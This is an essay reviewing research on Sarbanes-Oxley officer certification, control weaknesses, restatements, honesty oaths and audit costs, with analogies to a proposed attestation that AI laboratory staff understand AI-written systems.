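Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies come closest to reporting on what staff know when they disclose that their accountants lacked the skills for their work. Under the PCAOB's standard, a well-designed control is deficient if the person performing it lacks the competence to do so effectively. Auditors must consider competence when they test how a control operates, and they treat a change in key personnel as a reason for more testing. COSO's framework also includes a principle about attracting, developing and keeping competent people.

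In *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005), Weili Ge and Sarah McVay studied 261 companies that disclosed material weaknesses soon after the Act took effect. They concluded that poor control usually went with too few resources for accounting. Inadequate training was one of the kinds of weakness they recorded. Audit Analytics, a research firm that compiles company filings, still listed shortages of trained accounting staff among the most frequently cited problems in its reviews of later disclosures.

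In a typical disclosure, a company states that it did not have enough people with the accounting knowledge its transactions required. It may then hire a controller, bring in consultants or train its existing staff. Many companies have made such disclosures and carried on, which shows that a company can admit publicly, under its officers' signatures, that its staff don't know enough without being ruined.

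These disclosures are a poor measure of competence, though. A company usually reports a problem after someone has found an error or noticed an empty post, and it doesn't publish how much its accountants know when all seems well. Showing that a qualified accountant has only a shallow grasp of a complicated contract is much harder than proving that a post is empty, so the disclosures probably miss many such cases.

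The PCAOB's definition of competence is more useful for a laboratory. It covers people whose testing an auditor wants to use, and defines competence as the "attainment and maintenance of a level of understanding and knowledge" that lets them do their assigned tasks ably. This definition treats understanding as something people can lose and ties it to a particular task. For example, an engineer might know enough to restart a training run but not enough to approve a change to how the model learns.

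The rule on competence already applies where AI produces accounting entries. If an accountant at the furniture maker approves AI-drafted entries but can't tell a wrong entry from a right one, the approval is a deficient control, even if every entry so far has been correct. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could treat it as a deficiency when someone approves AI-written code they can't follow, even if the code hasn't failed.

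### Where the evidence gives way

Managers can easily sign sub-certifications without checking. A manager who receives the same form every quarter can sign "no exceptions" in a minute, whereas reporting an exception leads to questions and extra work just before a deadline. Companies don't publish these forms, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Even when a manager does check, a sub-certification is weak evidence by the PCAOB's criteria for testing, because it is an answer to a question from someone who often has an interest in the answer.

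Managers can also sign honestly without noticing that a control has lapsed. After the furniture maker's first clerk left in March, the warehouse manager might have believed that the finance department still matched the invoices, while the finance manager might have believed that a temporary worker did. Both could truthfully have stated that the controls worked "to my knowledge". It would help to ask for facts, such as who matched the invoices in June and how many they matched, because adding more signatures with the same qualifier would not reveal the lapse.

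Timing causes another problem, because companies spread their tests over the year but officers sign every quarter. If the furniture maker tested the matching in February and planned to test it again in October, the officers would sign two quarterly certifications after the clerk's departure with no test more recent than February's. The quarterly check for changes should pick up the departure, but only if someone recognizes its importance and reports it.

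The yearly audit does not fully close this gap. The auditor gives an opinion on the controls as they stand at the end of the year and does not need enough evidence for each quarter. If the auditor tested a control earlier in the year, the PCAOB requires the auditor to decide what further evidence is needed for the remaining months. Where the risk of change is low, asking staff whether anything has changed may be enough.

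The SEC may reduce how often officers sign. Its *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), another proposal from May, would let companies file one half-year report in place of their quarterly ones. According to White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*, the certifications and the disclosures about controls would then become half-yearly too. An officer of such a company would sign twice a year instead of four times. The change was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. Signing less often would bring the frequency of the claims closer to that of the testing, but it would also give officers fewer occasions to ask what had changed.

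An auditor who has tested an automated control may rely on that result in later years without repeating the test, if the auditor verifies that the control has not changed and that the company's controls over program changes and access still work. This rule makes sense for stable accounting software but would be of little use for systems that AI agents keep rewriting.

Finally, officers mostly read summaries. The internal auditor's worksheet records that the clerk missed 2 invoices out of 25. The finance department's report might describe this as an exception with a compensating control, and the slide that reaches the chief executive might show a green mark beside "revenue". Each step is reasonable, but the person who signs no longer sees that the green mark depends on one finance manager's monthly comparison. An officer can recover some of the lost detail by picking a few green marks each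 quarter and asking for the worksheets behind them.

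## Whether reporting improved, and how much the signature contributed

The best argument that certification worked is that the threat of prison makes officers question their staff before they sign, which should catch some errors and discourage some accounting tricks. If investors believe this, they should pay more for a company's shares once its officers have signed, especially if they doubted its accounts before.

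Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEO's/ CFO's swearing by the numbers*, found that after the SEC's order of June 2002, companies whose officers swore to their reports by August 14 saw their shares rise, on average, by more than the market's general movement would explain. The gain was larger at companies under investigation, at clients of Arthur Andersen, which had been Enron's auditor, and at companies that were aggressive in recording revenue. The gap between the prices at which dealers bought and sold the shares also narrowed. Dealers widen that gap when they fear that the people they trade with know more than they do, so the narrowing suggests that outsiders felt better informed.

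The best argument that certification did not work is that investors learned nothing new from it. Nearly every company gave the oath, and most of the exceptions were already in trouble. Issuing false accounts was already a crime, and an officer willing to commit it would presumably sign a false certification too. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied the 688 companies with the August 14 deadline. They found no unusual price movement when companies certified, and none around August 15 at the companies that had failed to. Haslem told Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

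An unchanged share price is weak evidence against certification, because more careful checking could take years to affect the accounts.

### How investors responded to the first signatures

Griffin and Lont (2003) studied 645 of the same companies and concluded that investors did respond. They measured how far each company's shares moved in a day, up or down, after subtracting the market's movement, and compared the summer of 2002 with the same weeks in 1995 to 2001. Shares moved more than usual around four dates: June 27, when the order took effect; July 25, when Congress passed the Act; August 2, when the SEC proposed certification for all public companies; and August 14.

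The effect was modest. Around August 14, the unexplained movement was about 0.18 of a standard deviation larger than usual, or about 0.13 after the researchers also removed movements common to each industry. The increase came mainly from companies that few analysts followed. Griffin and Lont found no such increase for certifications filed on other days.

Larger swings show that investors were reacting to something, but not that they trusted the accounts more. In a letter to the SEC, Griffin wrote that investors were uncertain and possibly confused about what certification would cost, and warned that companies would have to pay more to raise money if the effect lasted. Other news also came out around these dates. June 27 was two days after WorldCom's disclosure, and on July 25 Congress passed the rest of the Act along with certification.

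Griffin and Lont also explained why Bhattacharya's team might have missed a response. The team compared companies that certified with companies that did not, although many of the latter were simply late. It measured each day's price movement against an average that included the certification days, which makes an unusual day look more ordinary. It also did not adjust for earnings announcements on the same dates. These are fair criticisms of how the team measured the size of price swings, but they do less to explain why prices did not rise on average. Griffin and Lont also found no average rise in a later version of their study.

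Banks may have been an exception. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that certification raised the share prices of bank holding companies (companies that own banks), with an estimated total gain of 0.85% to 1% across 40 of them. The gain was larger for banks whose condition is hard for outsiders to judge, such as those that make risky loans requiring detailed knowledge of the borrower. Analysts' forecasts of these banks' earnings also moved closer together in the following year.

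All 40 banks certified on time, but the share-price gain on the day of signing was statistically significant only for those that signed at least five days early. Hirtle suggests that the first few signatures settled investors' doubts about the remaining banks. That is possible, but the result would be the same if a few early signers' shares had risen that day for some other reason.

The largest of these samples gives the least convincing result. *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation* (Bai, Hu and Hsiao, 2022) examined 833 companies and found significant gains on the day of filing at companies that submitted a clean statement, but not at those that explained why they could not certify. However, the second group had only five companies, and their average score was slightly higher than that of the clean group. Under the paper's method, the scores should also have a standard deviation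 of about 1 if certification had no effect, but the reported figure is 572, which suggests an error or an unexplained change of units.

In all these studies, companies signed at nearly the same time. Of the 589 companies in Bai and colleagues' sample that had a December year-end and a clean statement, 533 filed within the same two weeks or so. One piece of market news in that period could have moved hundreds of shares together, so the evidence is much weaker than the number of companies suggests. Investors' response also seems to have depended on who signed. Zhang and Wiersema (2009) argue in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification* that a chief executive's background affects how credible investors find the certification.

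The market evidence suggests that signatures somewhat reassured investors about companies they had particular reason to doubt, but did little for the typical company. Investors might have similar doubts about an AI laboratory, because outsiders know very little about what its staff understand. But auditors had examined the accounts that the banks signed, and the Federal Reserve, which supervises the banks, also reviewed them. An attestation without such checks would give investors less reason to feel reassured.

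### Why the signature is hard to isolate

The June 2002 order comes closest to testing the signature alone, and it was the only rule of its kind for about two months. By the end of August, all public companies had to certify, and the Act had created heavier criminal penalties, new restrictions on auditors and a new regulator, the PCAOB. Auditor attestation followed in 2004 for companies with a public float of at least $75 million. Meanwhile, Arthur Andersen had collapsed, and finance staff across the country had read about Enron. A study that compares accounts before and after 2002 measures the combined effect of these rules and events.

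To isolate the signature's effect, a researcher would need similar companies whose officers did not have to sign. Companies just below the order's $1.2 billion revenue threshold would make a good comparison with those just above it, but only until August 29, when officers of the smaller companies had to start signing too.

*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that companies that published certifications voluntarily, before the Act required them, were less likely to inflate their earnings. The new regulator and penalties cannot explain this difference, but the companies chose whether to sign, and managers with clean accounts had less to fear from signing. The certification may therefore have been a sign of honest reporting rather than a cause of it.

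### Earnings manipulation before and after the Act

Most research on the quality of accounts looks at accruals, the adjustments that make a company's earnings differ from the cash it took in. Suppose the furniture maker reports $40 million in yearly earnings but its operations brought in $25 million in cash. Its accruals are the $15 million difference, much of which may be money that customers owe for furniture they have already received.

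Researchers estimate how large the accruals should be from the company's sales growth and its property and equipment, using the pattern among other companies in the same industry and year. They call the remainder abnormal accruals:

Total accruals: $40 million − $25 million = $15 million

Expected accruals, from the industry pattern: $9 million

Abnormal accruals: $15 million − $9 million = $6 million

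The $6 million might come from a manager who understated how many customers would fail to pay, or from a genuine but unusually large order delivered in December. Researchers can't tell which from the figures, so they look for changes across many companies.

Mastrolia (2009), in *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?*, applied this method to quarterly accounts, which officers had to certify for the first time under the Act. Abnormal accruals shrank at companies that had previously managed their earnings aggressively, but grew at companies that had managed them little. Mastrolia concludes that certification and its penalties may work best on the worst offenders. However, some of the apparent improvement and decline could be regression to the mean. Companies selected for unusually high figures in one period tend to have lower ones in the next, and those selected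 for low figures tend to have higher ones, even if no law changes.

The most widely cited study of the whole Act, *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008), covers 8,157 non-financial companies between 1987 and 2005. Cohen and colleagues found that earnings manipulation through accruals rose steadily until 2002 and was especially high in 2000 and 2001. It fell significantly after the Act, but manipulation through real business decisions then rose.

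A chief executive who needs another $2 million of profit this quarter can assume that fewer customers will default, which changes only the books, or postpone factory repairs, which keeps the accounts accurate but may cost more later. In a survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, which Cohen and colleagues quote, 80% of finance executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value.

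Companies that only just met a target, such as last year's earnings or analysts' forecasts, showed the same shift. These companies are the most likely to have manipulated their results, so this strengthens the case that managers were changing methods. The shift would also make sense for an officer who has to sign a certification, because he or she can sign truthfully after postponing repairs but not after knowingly inventing an estimate.

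Even so, the comparison includes no companies that were not subject to the Act. Accrual manipulation had also peaked just before 2002 and might have fallen anyway, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that bad publicity and legal costs, as well as the new penalties, could have deterred managers. They also cite Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou, who found that companies reported their earnings more cautiously after certification began, but that study covers the same period, when several things changed at once.

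Later research has made the shift look less certain. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, had mixed success reproducing the study's original results, though their reworked analysis supported many of its conclusions. The two trends depended on some choices about how to set up the analysis, and there was less evidence after the Act that managers were substituting one method for the other.

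*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* extends the record to cover 1996 to 2018 and contradicts part of the earlier finding. After controlling for other influences, the researchers found that both kinds of manipulation fell soon after the reforms. Manipulation through real decisions stayed lower, but manipulation through accruals eventually returned to its earlier level. If that is right, the Act only temporarily improved the behavior that certification was most likely to affect. Officers signed the same text throughout, so either the signature lost its effect as it became routine or other things caused the early improvement.

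Someone drafting an understanding attestation should allow for the possibility that staff will move work from systems it covers to ones it doesn't, much as managers may have moved from adjusting estimates to putting off repairs. They should also not assume that a good result in the first two years will last.

### What changed in India

India's Companies Act of 2013 made officers certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones, so certified and uncertified accounts can be compared within the same company. Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, studied 4,128 listed companies for two years before and two years after the law.

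They looked for signs that managers had rounded profits up. A manager whose company has earned 598 million rupees may be tempted to report 600 million because it sounds better. If many managers do this, too many reported profits will have 0 as their second digit and too few will have 9. Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in many natural sets of numbers, predicts that about 12% of second digits will be 0 and about 8.5% will be 9.

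Before the law, the share of zeros and nines in annual profits differed from these predictions by more than chance would explain, but afterwards it did not. Shette and Kuntluru found no such change in quarterly profits and recommend extending certification to quarterly results. A general change in the economy or in business morals should have affected both annual and quarterly figures, because they come from the same companies.

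This is among the better evidence that the signature improved reporting, but it does not separate the signature's effect from other causes. Auditors examine annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones, and the 2013 law also tightened the rules on auditors. Stock exchange rules had for several years required officers of listed companies to give their boards a similar certificate, so the signature was less new than the comparison implies. Rounding up is also a small offense, and a manager who stops doing it may still be hiding a much larger problem.

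### What bankers, accountants and auditors thought

Engebretson and Meier (2011), in *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley*, mailed a questionnaire to five professional groups that work with company accounts, asking whether certification helps. They received 308 usable replies, a response rate of about 21%. Answers ranged from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so a low average means agreement.

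| Statement about certification | Bankers | Financial analysts | Public accountants | Accounting teachers | Internal auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps companies identify risks and control their operations | 2.96 | 2.53 | 2.91 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| It ensures that reports are not false or misleading | 3.70 | 3.55 | 3.95 | 3.90 | 3.51 |
| Its costs outweigh its benefits | 2.34 | 3.04 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.44 |
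| Officers cannot know what is happening at all their operations | 2.31 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.56 | 2.84 |

All five groups doubted that certification guarantees accurate reports, though few rules could meet that standard. Most leaned toward thinking it makes companies pay more attention to their controls. Bankers, who rely on these accounts when they lend, were the most skeptical of certification's value. Internal auditors were more favorable, and Engebretson and Meier point out that the Act gave internal auditors more influence over their employers.

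The last row of the table matters most for an AI laboratory. Every group tended to agree that officers cannot know what is happening throughout a large company, but no group outside banking thought this made certification a waste of money. These views are consistent if the value of signing lies in the controls that officers must set up because they can't see everything themselves. However, the survey covers only opinions and did not include the officers who sign.

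### What the outside auditor adds

Officers certify their reports whether or not their company needs an auditor's opinion on its controls. Comparing companies on either side of the auditor-attestation threshold can therefore help show what the auditor contributes, but not what the signature does.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Peter Iliev, 2010) compares companies on either side of the $75 million line. Smaller companies could at first delay all of Section 404, including management's own assessment, so the comparison captures the combined effect of that assessment and the auditor's attestation. Iliev found that companies that had to comply reported more cautious earnings, as Congress had hoped, but that compliance was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

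The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, published the most recent official review, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). The review includes SEC figures on material restatements.

| Company type, 2014–2016 | Auditor's opinion on controls required? | Average share with a material restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Small (float below $75 million) | No | 2.5% |
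| Medium ($75 million to $700 million) | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large ($700 million or more) | Yes | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies, mostly young | No | 4.0% |

Medium companies restated no less often than small ones, which suggests that the auditor's opinion did not make accounts much more reliable. The figures for large companies and emerging growth companies give more support to attestation, but these companies also differ from the others in size or age, which could explain the difference.

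Restatements are also an awkward measure, because they count only errors that somebody found. An auditor who tests controls may uncover mistakes that nobody would have noticed at an exempt company. Medium companies could therefore have more accurate accounts and still restate just as often.

Other counts suggest that exempt companies do worse. They accounted for 62% of all restatements in 2023, according to Audit Analytics figures cited by GAO, but make up only about half of companies. GAO also examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among the exempt companies, 41 of 56 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. GAO did not design the sample to represent all companies, and because the sample included only companies that restated, it cannot show whether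 attestation prevents restatements.

A more direct test is whether auditors report weak controls before the resulting problems become public. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. In 34% of cases, the auditor had given an adverse opinion on controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. In the other 66%, the auditor had given a favorable opinion and revised it only after the problem became public, which is consistent with Rice and Weber's research on weaknesses that companies failed to disclose. In a 2017 study of 127 frauds, auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 28% of cases.

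An auditor who warns about a third of bad accounts is useful, but investors also need to know how often such warnings are false alarms. The Center for Audit Quality found that companies with material restatements were more likely to have ineffective controls, but a report of ineffective controls did not predict a restatement. Evidently, many companies with weak controls never publish a serious error, or never discover the ones they publish.

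Investors may still value the auditor's work. Several studies in GAO's review found that emerging growth companies had to sell their shares at lower prices when they first listed, or that the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was wider. But Congress relaxed several disclosure rules for these companies at once, so the lack of auditor opinions may explain only part of the difference. Respondents to a survey of 14 biotechnology executives believed that attestation improved their controls and the reliability of their accounts, but helped less with detecting fraud.

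The auditor probably improves controls somewhat, but the evidence that this prevents serious errors is weak. A laboratory that hired outside examiners to test its staff should expect even conscientious ones to miss some misunderstandings.

### Whether signing makes people more honest

Some people defend signatures on the grounds that signing a statement reminds you to tell the truth. The best-known evidence for this was a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. They reported that people cheated less if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. They ran two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage.

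Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new experiments with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. All five of the original authors worked on the last experiment, which repeated one from their 2012 paper with 1,235 people instead of 101. The team also reported that the two groups of insurance customers had odometer readings that differed by about 15,000 miles before the original experiment began, which should not happen with random assignment. In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

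This episode has less bearing on certification than it might seem to, because the 2012 claim was about where people sign. Sarbanes-Oxley depends on whether signing is better than not signing, and Kristal and colleagues said they had too little evidence to judge that. The evidence they had was not encouraging. Officers sign at the end, after their staff have prepared the report, and two experiments, one in the 2012 paper and one by Kristal and colleagues, found no difference between people who signed at the end and people who signed nothing.

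Other experiments have directly compared signing with not signing. In *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top of a form exaggerated their results, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. The difference is large, but the sample is very small. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* draws on seven larger studies with designs registered in advance, and suggests that a written promise to be honest has a small effect.

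The best evidence comes from *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2024). In the experiment, 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States took either no oath or one of 21 oaths that experts had proposed and selected, then played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, although the experts' guesses were more accurate.

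So the wording of an oath matters, and people are bad at choosing it without testing. The SEC prescribed the certification text for every public company without such an experiment. Before settling on an attestation that staff understand AI-built systems, a laboratory or regulator could test several versions.

These experiments are limited as evidence about executives. Participants made their promise before they had a chance to cheat, while officers certify a report that already exists. Participants also played for small sums and did not risk prison. They did not sign the same words every quarter for ten years, and that repetition might weaken any effect.

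They also knew whether they were lying, whereas an executive who signs a false report often doesn't know it is false. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, online workers reported how many times a coin had come up heads. Fewer of them told the biggest possible lie if they had first taken an oath, but the oath had a negligible effect on how many shirked the task. An executive who signs without checking is more like a shirker than a liar. If the result carries over, a solemn declaration would do little to make a laboratory's leader find out what staff understand, so the statement would need to require specific checks.

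### What compliance costs

The signature itself adds little work. The SEC's early estimate was five extra hours per report, or about 20 hours a year for a company that reports quarterly. Companies spend far more on the controls and tests that make it reasonable to sign, and GAO warns that these costs are difficult to separate from other spending. For example, an accounting system that helps a company comply also helps it send out bills.

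GAO takes its figures for the cost of a company's own work from a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti. Companies with a single location spent an average of about $700,000 a year, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. Companies with more than $10 billion in revenue averaged about $1.8 million. That last figure is less than 0.02% of revenue, but small companies spend a much larger share of theirs, because some of the work takes the same effort at any size.

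The auditor's opinion adds to the cost. GAO studied 98 companies that became subject to auditor attestation between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change, and roughly leveled off afterwards. In a separate analysis that controlled for revenue, companies subject to attestation paid 19% more in audit fees than exempt ones. One biotechnology company expected its audit fee to rise from $500,000 to $1 million, and expected another $400,000 in internal costs.

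People in the industry disagree about whether costs are still rising. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB's demands for the increase. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Protiviti's surveys and GAO's fee data both suggest that typical costs have been fairly flat in recent years.

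Nobody has measured the benefits in a way that allows a direct comparison with these figures. If attestation prevented a material restatement each year at one company in every hundred, that would be a large effect, since only about 2.5% of small companies restated each year.

Cost per restatement prevented: $219,000 × 100 = $21.9 million

A serious accounting error could easily cost investors more than that at a company worth $5 billion, but spending that much to prevent one would be poor value at a company worth $60 million. The restatement figures do not clearly show even this much prevention, so the case for attestation also depends on benefits that are harder to count, such as better controls and cheaper borrowing.

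The value of the signature is even more uncertain. If Hirtle's estimate for banks were typical, a 1% gain at a $10 billion company would pay for decades of compliance. But if Bhattacharya's team is right about companies in general, investors gained nothing that showed up in the share price. Even then, certifying would be worth a few hours of an officer's time if it led to one useful question a year.

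Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told a House subcommittee that financial regulation also has indirect costs, which companies of any size may face. At an AI laboratory, these would probably exceed the cost of the paperwork. If 500 engineers each spent two hours a week studying AI-written code, the laboratory would give up 1,000 hours of their time a week.

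## When the signed statement is false: detection and punishment

A false certification looks the same as a true one when an officer signs it. It is usually discovered months or years later, when the company restates its accounts and explains what went wrong. Suppose the furniture maker reported last year that its controls were effective, but now has to remove $30 million of undelivered orders from last year's sales because nobody was matching invoices to shipping slips. When the company explains the correction, it also admits that its report on controls was wrong.

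Neither an investor nor a prosecutor can tell from a restatement alone whether the officers lied. The officers may never have found the gap, they may have found it and thought it minor, or they may have known it was serious and kept quiet. The company would have to publish the same correction in all three cases.

Sometimes the officers weren't even careless. The share of financial companies with ineffective controls rose from 9.5% in 2020 to 18.8% in 2021, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. Guidance from regulators had led many SPACs (shell companies that raise money to buy a business) to restate their accounts. The restatements probably made companies change their assessment of controls they already had, since controls are unlikely to have become so much worse at so many companies in one year.

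### How few companies had warned investors

To measure how often companies miss or hide a weakness in their controls, researchers need a sample of companies that certainly had one. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) used companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. They then examined the control reports issued with the original, incorrect accounts.

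Rice and Weber found that only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The others had stated that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years of the study, so companies were not getting better at this with practice, and investors could not assume that fewer reported weaknesses meant better controls.

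Rice and Weber's sample ran from November 2004 to the end of 2009, according to *Disclosure behavior of non-restating firms* (Janssen, 2018), a master's thesis that extended their research. They read the companies' own explanations to check whether weak controls had caused each restatement. They could confirm this for 78% of the restatements and dropped the rest.

Some kinds of company were more candid than others.

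| Company's situation | Reported its weakness | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needs to raise money | Less often | Bad news makes it more expensive to borrow or sell shares |
| Large | Less often | Unclear, and later evidence conflicts |
| Pays its auditor a lot for other services | Less often | The auditor has more business to lose |
| Uses one of the largest audit firms | Less often | These firms may correct many errors despite weak controls, so few such cases end in a restatement |
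| In financial distress | More often | Investors and auditors are already watching closely |
| Auditor puts in more work | More often | More testing finds more flaws |
| Has reported a weakness or restated before | More often | People know where to look |
| Has new managers or a new auditor | More often | Newcomers can blame their predecessors |

If companies failed to report weaknesses only because they had not noticed them, a need for money should make little difference. The pattern suggests that some people looked less hard, or said less, when admitting a weakness would have been expensive. But a fast-growing company may both need money and have an overstretched finance department that misses weaknesses, so the pattern does not prove that anyone hid anything.

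Janssen repeated the analysis with data up to 2016 and confirmed most of its findings, except that larger companies in this sample were more likely to report a weakness. Janssen counted every restatement as proof of a weakness, whereas Rice and Weber had checked. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 56 companies that admitted weaknesses for 2004 only in amended reports with 344 that disclosed them in their original reports. The late reporters tended to be larger, to use one of the four largest audit firms, and to pay a higher proportion of their fees for services other than the audit.

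Larry Ribstein, a law professor and critic of the Act, pointed out in *The ineffectiveness of internal controls reporting* (2011) that companies were least likely to report a weakness when they were asking investors for money, which is when investors most need to know. Rice and Weber were more careful. They studied only companies that restated, and they warned that companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement might behave differently.

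### Why auditors miss weaknesses

The auditor is supposed to catch control weaknesses that management misses. *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, by Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, examined confidential PCAOB records of the flaws auditors found and the faults inspectors found in the audits. One important reason auditors missed weaknesses was that they had not selected the relevant control to evaluate. An earlier paper by the same researchers, which Janssen cites, found that auditors generally judge a flaw's severity correctly once they know about the flaw.

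At the furniture maker, this would mean the auditor carefully tested thirty controls over sales but left out invoice matching. Someone examining an AI laboratory's engineers could make the same mistake by asking good questions about the wrong part of the training code.

Auditors also have commercial reasons not to find weaknesses. A study described in CFO's *Don't Make Me Look Bad* concluded that the market penalizes auditors who report material weaknesses in their clients' controls, even though such reports are useful to investors and might be expected to improve the auditor's reputation.

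The PCAOB inspects audit firms and publishes reports on what it finds. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors criticized more of a firm's audits of controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions. The additional opinions went to clients that deserved them, which suggests that the auditors were looking harder and not just being more cautious. Audit fees also rose.

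This pressure may be weakening. The PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it audits at least 100 public companies, and six firms currently do. In September 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* asked whether the SEC or the PCAOB's new board was diluting the findings on the largest firms. If so, auditors would have less reason to report weaknesses, and fewer false certifications would come to light.

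### What happened to companies that had warned

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found that when companies' accounts turned out to be wrong, those that had warned investors about weak controls fared worse than those that had not. The study covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Before restating, 134 had reported a material weakness and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak.

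The warning rate depends on which companies should have warned.

All restating companies: 134 ÷ 659 = 20.3%

Companies that admitted a weakness before or after: 134 ÷ (134 + 314) = 134 ÷ 448 = 29.9%

The lower figure counts all 659 companies as having had a weakness to report, though some may not have had one. The higher figure leaves out 211 companies that never admitted a weakness, some of which probably had one. By either figure, at least two-thirds of the companies gave no warning, which is close to what Rice and Weber found earlier.

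The researchers then compared what happened to the two groups after they restated.

| Consequence | How much more likely at companies that had warned |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action by shareholders | 5% to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15% to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6% to 9% |

These figures account for the size of the error, how long it lasted and how investors reacted to the news. The evidence on SEC action was weaker than the rest. The researchers also examined cases with signs of deliberate misreporting separately, where failing to warn should have been riskiest, and again found that companies that had warned were more likely to face penalties than those that had not.

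Rice and colleagues suggest that warning of weak controls takes away management's best excuse. An officer who reported in March that the sales controls were weak cannot easily claim in November to be surprised that sales were overstated. If the officer had reported that the controls were effective, a lawyer would have to disprove that claim of surprise. David Weber said in UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) that the team had expected to find light penalties for failing to warn, but found very few consequences for anyone.

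Other explanations are possible. Companies in financial distress are more likely to report weaknesses, and they may also be more likely to replace their managers. The companies that warned may have had worse controls in ways the statistics did not capture. A board may also have dismissed a chief executive for failing to fix a known problem, which is reasonable and not a punishment for disclosing it.

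The study also covers only companies that later restated their accounts. It leaves out companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate. The results therefore show that reporting a weakness is a disadvantage if the accounts later prove wrong, but not that it is a disadvantage overall.

Disclosing weak controls can hurt a company even if it never restates its accounts. Janssen's review of earlier research includes studies in which companies that disclosed weaknesses paid more to borrow, although the evidence on whether shareholders demanded higher returns is mixed. In one of these studies, lenders writing loan contracts relied less on a company's accounts after it disclosed a weakness, but not after it restated them.

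Dan Goelzer, a lawyer at Baker & McKenzie and a former member of the PCAOB, advised companies not to take the wrong lesson from this. He wrote in *Study: Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015) that a warning increased SEC risk by a fairly small amount, and that the SEC would probably pursue anyone it caught hiding a known weakness. His advice is sensible for an officer who knows of a weakness, but it gives other officers no reason to look for one.

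Rice and colleagues wanted stricter enforcement but accepted that it would be difficult because judging controls takes so much discretion. Matthew Ege, who had studied control weaknesses and fraud, later said that the new findings gave regulators another reason to penalize companies that leave weaknesses out of their reports (American Accounting Association, 2017).

### Which chief executives lose their jobs

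Being subject to strict rules may itself protect an executive. In *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022) studied how often companies replaced their chief executive in the year after announcing a restatement. They compared companies that were exempt from Section 404 because their public float was below $75 million to companies just above that threshold. Their main sample had 84 companies, all with a float below $150 million, and covered restatements announced between 1997 and mid-2006.

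| Replaced the chief executive | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from Section 404 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Subject to Section 404 | 6 of 27 (22%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |

After adjusting for company size, press coverage and the seriousness of the error, the researchers estimated that exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive, while the other companies became 26% less likely to do so. They found no change for chief financial officers, who are more directly responsible for the accounts.

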